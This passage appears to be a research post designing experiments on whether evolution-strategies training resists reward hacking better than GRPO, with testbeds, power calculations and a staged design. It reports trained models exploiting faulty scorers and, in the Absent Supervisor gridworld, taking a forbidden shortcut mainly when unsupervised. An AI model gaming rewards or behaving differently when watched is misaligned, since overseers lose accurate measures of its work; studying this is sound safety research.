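The noise should match the noise in the ES runs. In the code that Qiu and colleagues used, the random number generator restarts with the same seed for each layer, so the noise in different layers is partly correlated. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant difference between this noise and fully independent noise, but copying this detail would remove one possible objection.

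### Measuring how fragile exploits are

A commenter on *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* proposed a test that requires no further training. Researchers would take hacked and honest models with similar proxy rewards, add noise to their weights at several scales σ, and plot the average reward against σ. With five noise scales, 100 noisy copies per scale, and 100 prompts per copy, the test takes 50,000 responses per model, slightly fewer than one conciseness run.

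Both models should come from the same training method, because ES might produce flatter solutions whether or not they are hacked. The comparison should use average reward, because that is what ES optimizes. Ackermann and colleagues recorded the largest drop in reward, which could reflect a single unlucky copy. Smoothing can explain a preference for the honest model only if the honest model's noisy copies get a higher average reward than the hacked model's at the σ used in training.

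In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) repeatedly moved a network's weights in directions that hardly change its outputs, correcting for small errors along the way. In a simple simulated world called Boat Race, they moved from well-behaved agents to one that hacked its reward. An honest solution and an exploit can therefore lie in the same flat region, at least in small networks. But they can steer their method toward solutions with chosen properties, so this result does not show that random noise would lead training to the exploit.

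### The exploit should pay more, and accuracy needs its own score

Honest answers and the exploit earned the same score in the conciseness task, so a better test would reward the exploit more than the best honest answer. For example, a scoring program could give 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, but have a bug that gives 1.5 points for an empty answer. A model that left every answer empty would then outscore one that solved every problem.

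In the earlier example with two hills, noise protected against the narrow exploit until the exploit's peak reward passed about 2.6. Repeating the experiment with bonuses of different sizes would show whether ES has a similar threshold.

The proxy reward can't show whether the model is doing the task. With the faulty scoring program, a model could average 0.75 by solving three quarters of the problems or by leaving half the answers empty and getting the rest wrong. KL divergence can't show this either, because a model that hacks the reward can be closer to the base model than one that does the task.

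*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a suitable setup for legal reasoning. GRPO trains on a proxy based on surface features of the response, while the program records a true reward without using it in the updates. Researchers should also avoid using the true reward to choose the learning rate or checkpoint, because it would then influence the result.

### Testbeds in which policy-gradient training hacks

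Several recent testbeds nearly meet these requirements. In the mathematics experiment by Deng and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and the true reward peaked at 0.505 before it collapsed. Exploiting the loophole raised the proxy reward because the model could solve only about half of the problems honestly. Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar collapse when an AI judge scored mathematics answers. In both cases a perfect honest answer could probably get full marks, so the exploit scores higher only on problems the model can't solve.

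In the coding testbed *Countdown-Code*, most models hacked only after fine-tuning on examples of hacks. Such examples could raise a low hacking rate enough to compare methods, but they also teach the model the exploit, so the experiment would not test whether a method finds it through exploration.

Reward models are useful here because their scores often have no fixed maximum, so an exploit can score higher than any good answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most of the trained models' responses, and even to their reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

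*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses Gao and colleagues' gold-reward setup, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Some of the trained models have only 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, which makes dozens of runs more practical.

### The AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest example of an exploit that earns more reward than honest behavior. Each of its small simulated worlds has a visible reward for training and a hidden performance score for what the designer wants. The two reinforcement learning agents tested learned to raise the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score where the reward and the score differed.

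In Absent Supervisor, the agent has to reach a goal, and a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes. Crossing the tile always lowers the hidden score by 30 points, but it lowers the visible reward by 30 points only when the supervisor is present. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent earns 47 visible points and 17 hidden ones. The safe route earns roughly 40 on both.

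Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights using GRPO. The next table gives approximate results for the larger models:

| World and model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
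| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

The third run of the 7-billion-weight model in Absent Supervisor stalled. The runs with 14 billion weights ended before training had converged.

The gap between the two scores shows how often the model took the shortcut across the tile. Half of the episodes have no supervisor, so a model that crosses the tile once in each of those has an average gap of 15 points. Both Absent Supervisor rows have a gap of about 15, so these models apparently took the shortcut in almost every unsupervised episode. A model that also took it under supervision would average 32 visible points. The largest model earned about 40, so it seems to have learned to take the shortcut less often when supervised.

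Boat Race is less suitable for testing resistance to an exploit that earns more reward than the intended behavior. The agent should drive laps around a track, but it can instead step back and forth onto one arrow tile. Each step subtracts 1 point and each arrow tile adds 3. Either way, the agent reaches an arrow tile about every second step, for about 25 points in 50 steps. A larger model that drove proper laps without this training earned 24, slightly more than the models that hacked. The exploit and the intended behavior therefore earn nearly equal reward, much as in the conciseness task.

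Running ES on the lap-driving task could test whether it explores better than GRPO. Çağatan and Zhao report that GRPO never sampled a policy that completed laps. Finer credit assignment and an exploration prompt did not prevent hacking in Absent Supervisor, and rewarding more varied tokens did not help in either environment. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the model needs to commit to a different route for many steps, which the weight noise in ES should make it do. If ES learned to drive laps, its advantage would come from finding the honest behavior rather than from missing the exploit.

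### What researchers have already tried with ES

Nobody seems to have published an ES run on any of these testbeds, although the LessWrong post suggested trying one in an OpenAI reward-hacking environment. The loophole search by Liu and colleagues evolved written plans rather than model weights.

The ES runs by Dailey and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues cover parts of some tests, but their rewards offered no obvious exploit. The GRPO results above therefore have no matching ES results to compare against.

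### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose that GRPO hacks in 50% of runs and ES in 10%. A study has 80% power if it would detect this difference in 80% of repetitions. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hacking rates and p̄ is their average, here 0.3. The first term in the brackets is 1.27 and the second is 0.49. Their sum squared is 3.10, and dividing by 0.16 gives 19.4, or 20 runs per method.

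This formula is slightly optimistic for small samples. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, needs more runs:

| GRPO hacking rate | ES hacking rate | Runs per method, formula | Runs per method, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5 | about 7 |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | about 25 |
| 50% | 25% | 58 | about 66 |
| 20% | 5% | 76 | about 88 |

It therefore helps to choose a testbed where GRPO hacks often. The conciseness experiment used four seeds per setting. With four runs per method, the difference is significant under the exact test only if all four GRPO runs hack and no ES run does. If the true hacking rates were 50% for GRPO and 10% for ES, this would happen 4% of the time.

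Comparing the methods' average accuracy can take fewer runs than comparing how often they lead to hacking. Each method needs roughly 16(s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. If both are 10 percentage points, 16 runs per method are enough. But if half the runs end near 0% accuracy because the model hacked the reward and the other half end near 60%, the standard deviation is about 30 points and most of this advantage disappears.

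### A complete design

A full experiment could build on the faulty mathematics scorer. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights would train on grade-school problems, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 for an empty one. Before training, the researchers would check that the base model leaves the answer empty about once in 1,000 responses, because GRPO might not find the exploit either if the rate were much lower, and the experiment would hardly test exploration if it were much higher.

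The main comparison would have three groups of 25 runs each: ES, GRPO without a KL penalty, and GRPO with one. The third group matters because a developer can already add a penalty. The researchers would choose the settings for each group using the proxy reward alone, then train until the reward stopped rising. They would save models often and test them on new problems, recording proxy reward, accuracy, the share of empty answers and KL divergence. A run would count as hacked if the final model left more than half of its answers empty.

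An ES run with 30 perturbed models and 64 problems per iteration scores 960,000 responses in 500 iterations, about a third as many as in each Countdown run by Qiu and colleagues. Some runs would probably need more than 500 iterations.

| Result for ES compared with GRPO without a penalty | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks about as often, at the same proxy reward and after similar training | no protection from this exploit | repeat with a smaller bonus |
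| Hacks later, at about the same proxy reward | slower optimization | compare the time each method takes to learn the honest task |
| Stops improving below the reward at which GRPO starts to hack | weaker optimization | try larger steps and a larger population |
| Passes that reward with high accuracy and few empty answers | smoothing, exploration or closeness | run the second stage |
| Hacks more often | weight noise makes this exploit easier to find | vary σ |

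The second stage would begin with the noise measurements, since the models for them are already saved. The researchers would then run ES 25 times at half the original σ and 25 times at double the original, with the learning rate unchanged. They would also continue training ten hacked GRPO models with each method and with the shuffled-reward control. They would run GRPO with weight noise and ES with sampled decoding 25 times each.

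Smoothing would be the best explanation if weight noise reduced reward more in models that hack than in models that don't, ES produced more hacking at the lower σ, and ES removed the exploit from a model that already hacked. Adding weight noise to GRPO should then also reduce hacking. Exploration would be the best explanation if ES produced more hacking at the higher σ or with sampled decoding, and did not remove an exploit that the model started with.

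If ES hacks less because it stays close to the base model, hacking should depend on KL divergence from that model and hardly on the noise scale σ. GRPO with a KL penalty should then hack about as rarely as ES at the same KL divergence. If ES fails to find the exploit in ordinary training but also abandons it when started from a hacked model, both exploration and smoothing would contribute.

Giving an empty answer is a single behavior that earns the bonus on every problem, the kind of exploit that random changes to the weights should produce most easily. A second version of the experiment could give the bonus for a different wrong answer on each problem, with a hint in the prompt. If ES resisted only the second version, its protection would probably depend on the exploit being hard to find through one change to the weights.
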